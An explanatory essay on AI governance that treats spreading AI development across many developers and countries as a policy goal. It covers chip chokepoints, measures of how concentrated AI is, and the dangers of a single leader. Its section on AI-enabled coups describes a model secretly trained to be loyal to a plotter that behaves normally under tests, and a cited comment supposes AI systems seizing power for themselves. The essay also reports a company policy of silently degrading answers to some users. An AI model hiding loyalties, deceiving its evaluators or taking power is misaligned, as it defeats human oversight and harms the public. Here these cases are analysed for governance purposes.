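# Supporting many AI developers in many countries as a governance goal

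## What a multi-actor AI ecosystem is

A multi-actor AI ecosystem is one in which several independent developers, in several countries, can build or control capable AI. The world of late 2026 only partly fits that description. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Everyone else mostly uses what those companies sell or give away. Many governments would like a larger role. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have funded national computing power to back it.

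Many of these countries are called middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry or market size to influence AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, counting only places that host no frontier developer but still have influence as markets or rule-makers. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their training runs below 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Californian law that Schwab and colleagues use to define the frontier.

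An "independent" developer is one that answers to its own owners and its own government, but some of its suppliers can still stop its work. No country makes everything that AI requires. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that even the United States and China rely on foreign suppliers for the machines that print advanced chips and on factories in Taiwan.

### The layers of production, and who can block whom

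The AI supply chain runs from raw materials to the user. Economists call its early end upstream and the user's end downstream. A chokepoint is a step controlled by so few suppliers that they can block everyone downstream.

Training and running an AI model takes an enormous amount of processing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) traces the supply chain for these chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. Factories in Taiwan produce most of the leading-edge processors, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply that memory. The chip designer Nvidia sells most of the finished AI chips. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a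 metal that some chips need.

Any of these companies could refuse a customer, but governments can also block sales through export controls, which are legal requirements to get permission before sending a good, technology or service abroad. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The price of a material is a poor guide to the damage such a ban can do. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only about a thousandth. But a factory that can get no gallium cannot make the chip, so Akimitsu treats lost supply, rather than higher prices, as the real threat upstream.

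Data centres house the chips, and the power to block a developer's access to them is split. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate cloud computing, which rents out compute over the internet, so a developer without its own data centre depends on their terms and on the government they answer to. Electricity supply is local. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, and the wait depends on physics and the pace of approvals far more than on any company's market share. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats energy as possibly the greatest advantage middle powers have, since the Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold air that lowers the cost of cooling. But a domestic data centre still runs on imported chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite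 an index of national AI projects which found that countries building their own centres to escape American cloud companies had mostly shifted their dependence to another layer of American technology.

To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through AI chips and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Nobody has a monopoly on training, but the expense and the shortage of people who have done it before keep newcomers out. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal unit for frontier developers in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. Anyone who controls chips or capital can therefore block a would-be developer. A country that has a developer can also lose it if a foreign company buys it, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind, one of the best, for around $500 million in 2014.

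Once a model is trained, whoever holds its weights controls it, because anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private, and open-weight if the developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release, so a developer that publishes them can no longer block access to the model. Some leverage remains, because users still need chips to run the model, and the developer or its government can decline to release the next one.

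Customers of a closed model reach it through an API, an interface that sends their requests over the internet to the provider's servers. The provider therefore keeps control after release and can monitor how people use the model, tighten its filters, cut off a customer or shut down the service. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these among the controls that disappear with an open release. The provider's government can also force it to restrict access. In June 2026, American export controls cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two strongest models. Fortune (2026) reported that they lost access to the more widely used one for two weeks.

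Applications are the last layer: chatbots, coding tools, software for hospitals and banks. Anyone who builds an application on another company's closed model can lose it overnight. But governments also have leverage over developers at this layer, because they can keep a product out of their markets even when they have no say over how the developer built the underlying model. Schwab and colleagues found that where governments outside the United States and China do impose AI duties, the duties fall mainly on the businesses that deploy, buy or host AI systems. A government with a large market can use the threat of exclusion in a negotiation, but this may work only once, since a provider that has been threatened will look for customers elsewhere.

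In practice, the layers overlap. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on public documents about the dealings of about 9,700 organisations and describes a network with loops in it. One company may rent out compute, train its own models on it and sell applications too, so that it competes with the customers it supplies. Investment can also be circular, as when one firm funds a second, which funds a third that holds a stake in the first. Ten companies at one layer can therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent actors if most of them rent compute from the same supplier.

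The phrase "sovereign AI" covers AI that a country can build, run or govern without another country's permission. These are different abilities, though governments tend to use the one phrase for all of them. A ministry that installs an open-weight Chinese model in its own data centre can run the model without asking anyone, though it could not have built it. A country whose courts can order a foreign chatbot off the market has some power to govern AI, but may be unable to build or run any. Woodward and Rogoyski think many states could gain control over running, deployment, data and law, but could not train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Chatham House defines sovereign AI more loosely, as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. A country could meet that definition while importing nearly everything.

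### Three things "more actors" can mean

People who call for more actors in AI may want more developers at the frontier, more countries with capable models some way behind the frontier, or more people and firms using AI. These goals overlap enough that speakers conflate them, but they have different costs and measures of success.

Having more developers at the frontier means that more separate organisations can train models as good as the best. A new laboratory in California would add to that number, but it would not bring frontier development to Brazil or Japan. Akimitsu finds roughly this pattern today, with frontier development spread over many firms but concentrated in two countries. The goal is also very expensive. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about three and a half each year since 2020, so a developer that catches up has to find several times as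 much money the next year to stay at the frontier.

Helping more countries build capable models behind the frontier costs much less than helping them reach it. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the compute it originally took, before any gain from better chips. They write that a determined state can always build last year's model. Frontier lag is the natural measure of how far a model or country trails the best model. It is the time between a capability appearing in the best model and appearing in the model or country being compared. Whether a year's lag matters depends on the job. India's government-supported Sarvam models, which serve health care and education in Indian languages, can be useful without matching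 the leaders. A lag matters more to a cyber-defence agency facing attackers with newer models.

Policy writers use "diffusion" to mean more people and firms using AI. A country with electricity, phones, training, low prices and some trust can achieve this without a domestic developer, since all the models can come from abroad.

India shows how a gain on one of these can be a loss on another. In late 2025 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave Indian users free access to paid plans. The Star's *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025) reports a market-research firm's estimate that daily ChatGPT users in India rose 607 percent in a year to 73 million, which implies a starting point of around 10 million. That is a large gain for diffusion, and a government that cares about diffusion should welcome the offers. But CyberPeace's *The Hidden Cost of Free AI* argues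 that free access lets foreign companies sign up millions of users before Indian start-ups can catch up, and also gives those companies local data. The harm to Indian developers is a forecast, whereas the rise in users is an estimate of something that has already happened. If the forecast is right, allowing the offers gives more Indians access to AI but makes an Indian developer less likely to emerge, and banning them would do the opposite.

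### The rival goals

A multi-actor ecosystem competes with other pictures of how advanced AI should turn out, and each has serious supporters.

In a system with one national leader, a single country, in most versions the United States, keeps a clear lead through its companies or a government project, and others use its AI on its terms. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance about a June 2026 workshop, describes how this could happen. If frontier models pull far ahead of open ones, American technology could become central to the world economy and to international security, giving Washington great leverage.

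In a single international project, many governments would pool their money, compute and researchers in one organisation that builds the most advanced models for all of them. This project would replace separate developers, whereas a joint model from, say, four middle powers would add another developer to the field.

In a world with two balanced superpowers, the United States and China each stay strong enough that neither can dictate to the other, and other countries pick a side or bargain between them. The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip sees something close to this already, with the two powers in a winner-takes-all race and the remaining countries choosing among forms of "managed dependency".

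### Who asks for more actors, and why

In a January 2026 speech printed by the World Economic Forum, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). He was objecting to dependence on either great powers or giant cloud companies. His reason was that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon has little bargaining power and must accept what it is offered. He warned that a world of national fortresses would be poorer and more fragile, and he did not call for self-sufficiency. Emmanuel Macron had said more bluntly that there is "no such thing as happy vassalage" when he made the same complaint in 2025.

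In developing countries, the argument draws more on history. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a fear that American and Chinese language models will let outsiders define local reality, and cites one scholar who sees Latin America's push for its own AI as a contest between dependence and decolonisation. South Korea, a rich country, has a similar worry and wants models that give its own account of Korean history. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) adds a practical case. It points to the digital identity and payment systems that India, Brazil and others built for a fraction of what rich countries had spent on theirs, and calls for publicly built AI in the same spirit. Dependence figures in these debates, but according to the Stanford memo, large shared dangers such as biological weapons or out-of-control AI agents hardly do.

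Developers that publish their weights want more actors partly out of commercial interest, because they are among those additional actors. Mistral markets itself as the non-American choice, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says AI should be a tool "for empowerment, not dominance". It also promotes the fact that customers can run its open-weight models on their own machines, even offline, which they can't do with a model available only through an API. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, reports similar reasoning behind the April 2026 alliance between Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha, which came with a promise of $600 million from a German shareholder.

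Critics of concentrated power focus more on companies than on countries. Cen and colleagues list the usual worries: a few firms can set the terms of access, keep out rivals and capture their regulators, and a failure at one firm can spread to everyone who depends on it. A national champion in every country may not reassure these critics much if each one dominates its home market.

The superpowers call for more actors when the new actors would build on their technology. American public lenders such as the Export-Import Bank can help finance American AI abroad, though the Stanford memo reports doubts about how well they work. It also warns that Washington might see an organised "third stack", a full alternative to American and Chinese technology, as a security threat, which would give it a motive to draw countries away one at a time. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek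 publish weights that anyone can use, and some governments treat those models as insurance against the United States cutting off access. That protection extends only to models already released, since Beijing could restrict later ones.

### The order of decisions

Anyone who must act on the goal, or judge whether others have reached it, faces a run of decisions in which the later ones depend on the earlier:

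1. Which layer and which meaning of "more actors" is at stake, and how concentrated is that part of AI now?
2. Which is the greater danger, a single leader or many developers?
3. If more actors still look worth having, what should a particular country build for itself, what should it adapt from others, and what should it import?
4. Should it share out public compute, build models jointly with other countries, rely on open weights or release its own?
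5. Which chips, models and methods should governments keep from spreading, and from whom?
6. What safety rules should bind all the developers that result, and who can enforce them across borders?

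## Measuring how concentrated AI is

How concentrated AI looks depends on what one counts. People in nearly 150 countries use it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. Counting developers can also mislead. *Neural Network Effects*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that 14 companies had built something better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and surpassing a fixed level of performance gets easier every year, so the count keeps growing even if the leaders are pulling away.

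### Shares and the effective number of actors

A share is an actor's part of some total, such as sales, chips or models released. American developers are far ahead in sales. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

To turn a whole set of shares into one number, economists use the Herfindahl index. They square every actor's share and add up the squares:

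H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H), a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal actors score 0.1. The index squares each actor's share, which gives large actors more weight, so many tiny ones barely change the result. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of actors, the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same index. Competition authorities use the index to screen mergers. In their 2023 guidelines, American agencies classify a market as highly concentrated above 0.18 (which they write as 1,800), but that threshold is meant for companies selling in one market, so it is only a loose guide for countries.

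Models by country make a convenient example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, takes its counts from Epoch's list of "notable" models. In the revised edition, Stanford HAI credits the United States with 59 such models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with 8. These add up to 102, so for the three countries alone:

H = (59/102)² + (35/102)² + (8/102)² ≈ 0.335 + 0.118 + 0.006 ≈ 0.46

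The effective number of actors is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom had one model each. Including these five brings the total to 107 models, lowers the index to 0.42 and raises the effective number to 2.4.

AI looks much less concentrated when the models are grouped by developer instead of by country. Stanford HAI's chart shows 20 organisations, led by OpenAI with 20 models, Google with 14 and Alibaba with 11, and the effective number of developers is about 10. This is some reassurance for people worried about a corporate monopoly, but not for those worried about depending on the US or Chinese government.

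The count depends on judgement. Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, looking for technical advances, historical significance or many citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Stanford's first published count, based on February 2026 data, gave the United States 50 models, China 30 and South Korea 5. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that South Korea's science ministry then asked Stanford to check again, and the Korean total rose to eight, four of them from LG. The American and Chinese totals also rose, so the effective number of countries only moved from 2.3 to 2.4. Rankings are less stable. South Korea came third for 2025 alone, but tenth in a tally of everything on Epoch's list up to November 2025, also reported by The Asia Business Daily.

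A model's nationality can also be ambiguous. Stanford HAI counts a model once for every country where at least one of its authors works. Poleg's chart of the compute used to train frontier models avoids this double counting by dividing each multinational model equally among its countries. It still shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all of the compute.

An author's address also doesn't show where a model's weights came from. A laboratory in Seoul or Paris that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and trains it further can appear in the list as an independent national developer. In the extreme case, where all 13 models from outside the United States and China were built on Chinese weights, the effective number would fall from 2.4 to just under 2. Anyone judging a national programme should ask whether its developer trained the weights from scratch.

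### Counting compute or money instead

Concentration looks much worse when one counts AI chips or private money.

| What is counted | Largest shares | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models by developer, 2025 | OpenAI 21%, Google 15% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds, end of 2026 | US 50%, China 22% | 0.30–0.34 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Notable models by country, 2025 | US 55%, China 33% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
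| AI compute acquired since 2022 | US 72%, China 10% | 0.53–0.56 | 1.8–1.9 |
| AI compute acquired in first half of 2026 | US 78% | 0.61–0.66 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | US 83%, China 4% | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The effective numbers are ranges because some sources give only the largest shares or group countries into regions. The lower end is the effective number if each remaining block were a single country, and the upper end is the number if each block were split among many tiny countries.

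Epoch derives its compute shares from customs records and estimates of Chinese production. Customs records work well because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. The American share for the first half of 2026, reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, comes from the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and American export controls keep the best ones out. Counting chips instead of computing power would therefore nearly double China's apparent share. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

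A comparison of single data centres shows the same gap. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Its November 2026 estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028. The comparison mostly shows who can concentrate the most computing power in one place. It is a poor guide to national totals, since China may spread its chips over more sites.

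Nobody outside China knows the country's totals well. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026) reports that published estimates of its data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The paper's own estimate is over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. This makes China look much stronger than the chip data do, but it covers data centres of every kind. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in an earlier set of Epoch data as lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, around a third of all the compute in China, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 10 percent share missed all of these chips, China's true compute would be 50 percent larger, but the effective number for compute since 2022 would still rise only to about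 2.

Different actors can also host, own and use the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so a chip in Europe or Asia may belong to an American company. Chinese developers can also rent compute outside China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear very small because they rent nearly all the compute they use. A list of models has the opposite problem, because it shows these developers as fully separate from the cloud companies they rent from. In September 2026, Epoch began to publish estimates of who uses the compute (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

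Private investment is the most lopsided measure. American AI companies raised $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion. Whittaker's *AI and the Economy*, citing the AI Index, puts Britain third with $5.9 billion. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026* gives the world total as $344.7 billion. California alone took $218 billion according to The Next Web (2026), or more than 60 percent of the world total.

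These figures leave out state money, which matters most for China. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* cites the AI Index's estimate that state funds have put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000. Spread evenly, that is about $7 billion a year, which would raise China's 2025 figure by more than half but the effective number only from 1.45 to 1.5. Spending was probably higher in recent years, but even if all $184 billion had arrived in 2025, the effective number would be 2.3, about the same as for models. Western public funding is too small to change the results much. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in American federal contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024.

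Capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, is larger still. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, compared with a hoped-for €30 billion for the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories". Calculating a concentration index from these figures would require a world total, and the American figure is too broad because it includes warehouses and other things that have little to do with AI.

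### Frontier lag in months

Shares of chips or money measure the resources developers put into AI. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might be years behind or hardly behind at all. Frontier lag directly measures how far behind the developer is.

The usual yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. A simple average would not work, because tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch instead uses the kind of statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, which describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The formula for a model's expected result on a benchmark is:

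expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's capability C equals a test's difficulty D, its expected score is 50 percent, and this rises towards 100 percent as C rises above D. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded results at once. Because many models have taken some of the same tests, they can all be placed on one scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

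A model's score can be converted into a lag in months by finding when a leader's model first reached that score. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind the United States. This is roughly consistent with Epoch's average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026.

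Another way of converting the gap into time gives a longer lag. The American frontier rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. Kimi trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by 7.8 points, which is seven months of progress at that pace. The two methods give different results because the frontier moves in jumps, so a trailing model released just after a jump appears further behind when the lag is calculated from points than from dates.

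Measurement error is larger than either difference. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi is 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, Kimi would have trailed GPT-5 by eight months, and at the top it would have roughly tied with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. The true uncertainty is probably narrower, because errors in the scores of models evaluated on the same tests tend to be correlated. Still, a claim that China is "five months behind" should carry a margin of a few months either way. That estimate also describes spring 2026, and both countries have since released stronger models, including Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5.

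Some readers of the AI Index concluded that there was hardly any lag. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* puts the top American model's lead at just 2.7 percent in March 2026 and says that China has nearly erased the American advantage. A percentage is a bad way to express the gap when the scale has no natural zero, because it changes with the choice of zero, while a lag in months does not. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was about 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would have been 13 percent apart.

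The evidence for Europe and South Korea is thinner. Brookings judges that Korean models are not on a par with the best American and Chinese ones, and that Mistral is too small to vindicate separate national efforts in Europe. Neither judgement gives a lag in months, and neither does France's count of one notable model in 2025, since that model could be level with the frontier or two years behind it. An official can calculate Europe's lag the same way as Kimi's, by taking the best European score on the ECI and finding the first American model that beat it. But Europe has so few developers of general-purpose models that the result would depend heavily on when Mistral releases its models.

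Unreleased models distort all of these lags. Epoch's table includes an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind has not released and that has no ECI score. If American companies keep their best models in-house for six months while Chinese companies publish theirs at once, a public lag of five months would mean a real lag of eleven. The public figure may be enough for a government that cares about which products its citizens can use, but it should not satisfy one that fears a rival's secret lead.

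### Who can switch a system off

Shares and lags count an actor as independent if it has its own name and its own model, so they can miss dependence on a shared supplier. When American export controls took effect in June 2026, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and, according to Brookings, suspended its two strongest models for all users, including Americans. Counting the companies that built products on those models would not have revealed that they could all lose access at once.

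One way to measure concentration is to take an important system, such as a hospital's diagnostic software, and list every company and government that could stop it, how fast they could do so, and what would keep running afterwards. A model provider can close an API within hours, and a cloud company can shut off a rented server about as quickly. API access was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025, accounting for 47 of the 102 that Stanford HAI classified. A ban on chip exports acts more slowly, because a data centre can keep using the processors it already has, though it can't add to or replace them.

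Japan's Noetra project would make AI less concentrated by a count of developers and countries, but not by a test of what one government could switch off. It has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing Japanese models for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export law. If Washington refused a licence before delivery, the project would have no cluster, though a refusal afterwards would leave Noetra some years to find another supplier.

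The test can also produce a number, the largest share of a country's important AI services that any one government or company could stop. Suppose ten equal-sized suppliers serve a country's hospitals, and eight of them rent servers from American cloud companies. The effective number of suppliers is ten, but the US government could shut down 80 percent of the service. Replacing one of the eight with another start-up that uses the same clouds would change neither figure. Moving four of the eight to domestic servers would cut the share the US government could shut down to 40 percent, without adding any developers.

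## Judging the dangers of a single leader

Depending on one supplier is an ordinary business risk. People who warn against a single AI leader usually have something worse in mind: a company or state that could use AI to overpower everyone else. Their argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could give whoever controls it decisive economic or military power.
2. A single controller would face too few checks.
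3. Abuse or error would then be hard to reverse.
4. More independent developers would supply the missing checks.

Someone could accept every step of the argument except the last, for instance because they prefer one project under strict laws to ten under lax ones. People who want the United States to keep a clear lead are also at least as convinced as people who fear any leader that AI could bring decisive power, but they conclude that the right country needs to win.

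### Decisive power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of two or three years in superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest people) could be militarily decisive. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much. He thinks such an advantage could defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.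 In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly likens a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

A small lead might also widen by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that this happens whenever growth keeps speeding up, even if the leader and the follower are on the same path. If one economy always stays exactly a year behind another, and the leader grew by a fraction g over the past year, the leader is now 1 + g times as large as the follower. At 3 percent growth, the leader is 3 percent larger, which hardly matters. If output doubled every year, the leader would be twice as large, and if output grew tenfold, ten times as large.

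The argument is weakest where it moves from designing weapons to manufacturing them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had already built its better tanks, aircraft and munitions. A state whose AI designs a better missile interceptor in an afternoon still has to manufacture thousands of them. Aschenbrenner admits that frictions could slow everything down, but he answers that robots would speed up the factories too and that superhuman hacking needs no factory. There is some evidence for the point about hacking. Amodei takes the cyber risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence, though this falls far short of showing that AI could disarm a nuclear power.

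But the argument against a single leader does not depend on the extreme version. A president or company chief who wants to seize power in their own country has to overpower only its police, courts and army, and may already command some of them.

### Seizing power without other people's help

Taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers must obey the order to fire, officials must keep working for the new ruler, and a coup fails if too many refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace these people, so that a handful of plotters could take power without persuading anyone else. A head of state might openly build up armed robots and automated ministries that obey only him. Someone at an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal, and it would behave normally in tests and in government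 service until the person it served needed it. Exclusive access to the best model would help in either case, since nobody else could match the plotters' hacking, planning or weapons design.

A company could also gain this kind of power without plotting to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies use internally before or instead of releasing them, describes a government that comes to rely on one company's AI for critical operations. The company might then rival a state in intelligence analysis and cyberweapons without being accountable to voters. Myers West (2024), in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, argues that the few firms that control AI's inputs already have more economic power than many nations and use it to fend off regulation.

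In a milder case from 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, according to Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. The company reversed course after researchers protested. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make, and he writes that "good intentions are not a governance system." The reversal suggests that outside criticism can change a leading company's behavior, but it might not work on a company that had no competitors and didn't need customers.

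Defenders of a single project reply that the controller should be a democratic government, restrained by courts, elections and a legislature. Aschenbrenner argues this in *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of the same series. He expects the leading American laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government effort, and he prefers a public chain of command to leaving superintelligence in the hands of a start-up's chief executive. Yet *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such an effort might work, concedes that traditional checks and balances were not designed for power this concentrated. It proposes controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked.

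The nuclear comparison offers only limited reassurance. The American system is good at preventing anyone from launching a weapon without the president's order, but it lets the president give that order alone. Nuclear weapons can't run a ministry or watch a population, as advanced AI might, so a president who controls them still needs the cooperation of millions of people to govern. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also warns that people in authority may remove an AI project's safeguards once these become inconvenient.

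Amodei thinks AI will soon be too capable to leave entirely to governments or entirely to companies, and he wants checks on both. He proposes, for example, that autonomous weapons be subject to court orders and legislation, perhaps with a judicial panel holding an off switch, and that a citizen facing government action have access to AI as good as the government's. The Decoder reports his related worry that automated weapons leave too few "fingers on the button." These proposals would restore some of the chances to refuse an order that automation removes. They would have to be in place before a government automates its security forces, because afterwards the people who could insist on them would have less leverage.

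### Why mistakes might stick

The extreme case of a single leader is usually called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic would count as well as a tyranny. Bostrom notes that when one of many states goes bad, the others limit the damage. They may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and better-run neighbours give reformers an example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to limit the damage, and Bostrom thinks it might last forever with good enough surveillance and security technology.

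Honest error is dangerous for a similar reason. If every country relies on one developer's models, a flaw in their training appears everywhere at once, and there is no unrelated model to compare them with or fall back on. Whoever controls the models could also ration access to them. After the American export controls of June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers could turn to other suppliers, but a sole supplier's customers would have no alternative. A country without access would also lack the AI tools it needed to catch up.

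Even people who want a clear winner worry that one set of values could become entrenched. Aschenbrenner writes that past dictatorships always ended, but that a ruler with perfectly obedient robot police, mass surveillance and reliable lie detection could remove nearly every historical threat to his rule. He adds that he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, so he trusts experiment, competition and error correction. The same reasoning is also an argument against an American monopoly.

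*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the best objection to this part of the argument, which is that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent loss of power. Anyone who predicts either must explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain this for a state with automated security forces, which no longer depends on people who could once check it by refusing to cooperate. There is no comparable explanation for a company that merely dominates its market in a country where the courts still work, since judges can break it up and officials can regulate it. The claim that the loss of power would be permanent is therefore much better supported for states, or for companies that have captured one, than for market leaders.

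The plotters also risk losing control to the AI systems they use. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup must trust AI systems with the means of seizing power, and can't easily have other people supervise those systems at the same time. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them an opportunity to take power for themselves.

### The case for a clear lead

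Many people who want a single leader want one because they fear a worse tyrant. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that his primary concern is authoritarian governments building AI more powerful than America's and using it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people very deeply. He regards the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. His secondary concern is misuse of AI for cyber or biological attacks, along with models whose goals have gone wrong. He says that whether China publishes its models is irrelevant to his primary concern, because the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the army and the security ministry can use. Amodei's company is one of the leaders, so he has a commercial interest in American leadership, but he has held this position for years, and whether the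 fear is justified does not depend on who voices it.

Another reason to want a large lead is that it gives a developer time. Aschenbrenner expects that a responsible developer of superintelligence should slow down at times, perhaps by six months, to make sure it can trust its systems. A country two years ahead could do this and still lead by 18 months, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause. On the public scores of spring 2026, the best Chinese model trailed by about five months, which is less than the pause he has in mind. Anyone who relies on this argument has to explain where a two-year lead would come from. Secret American models might already provide part of it, and tighter chip controls might add more.

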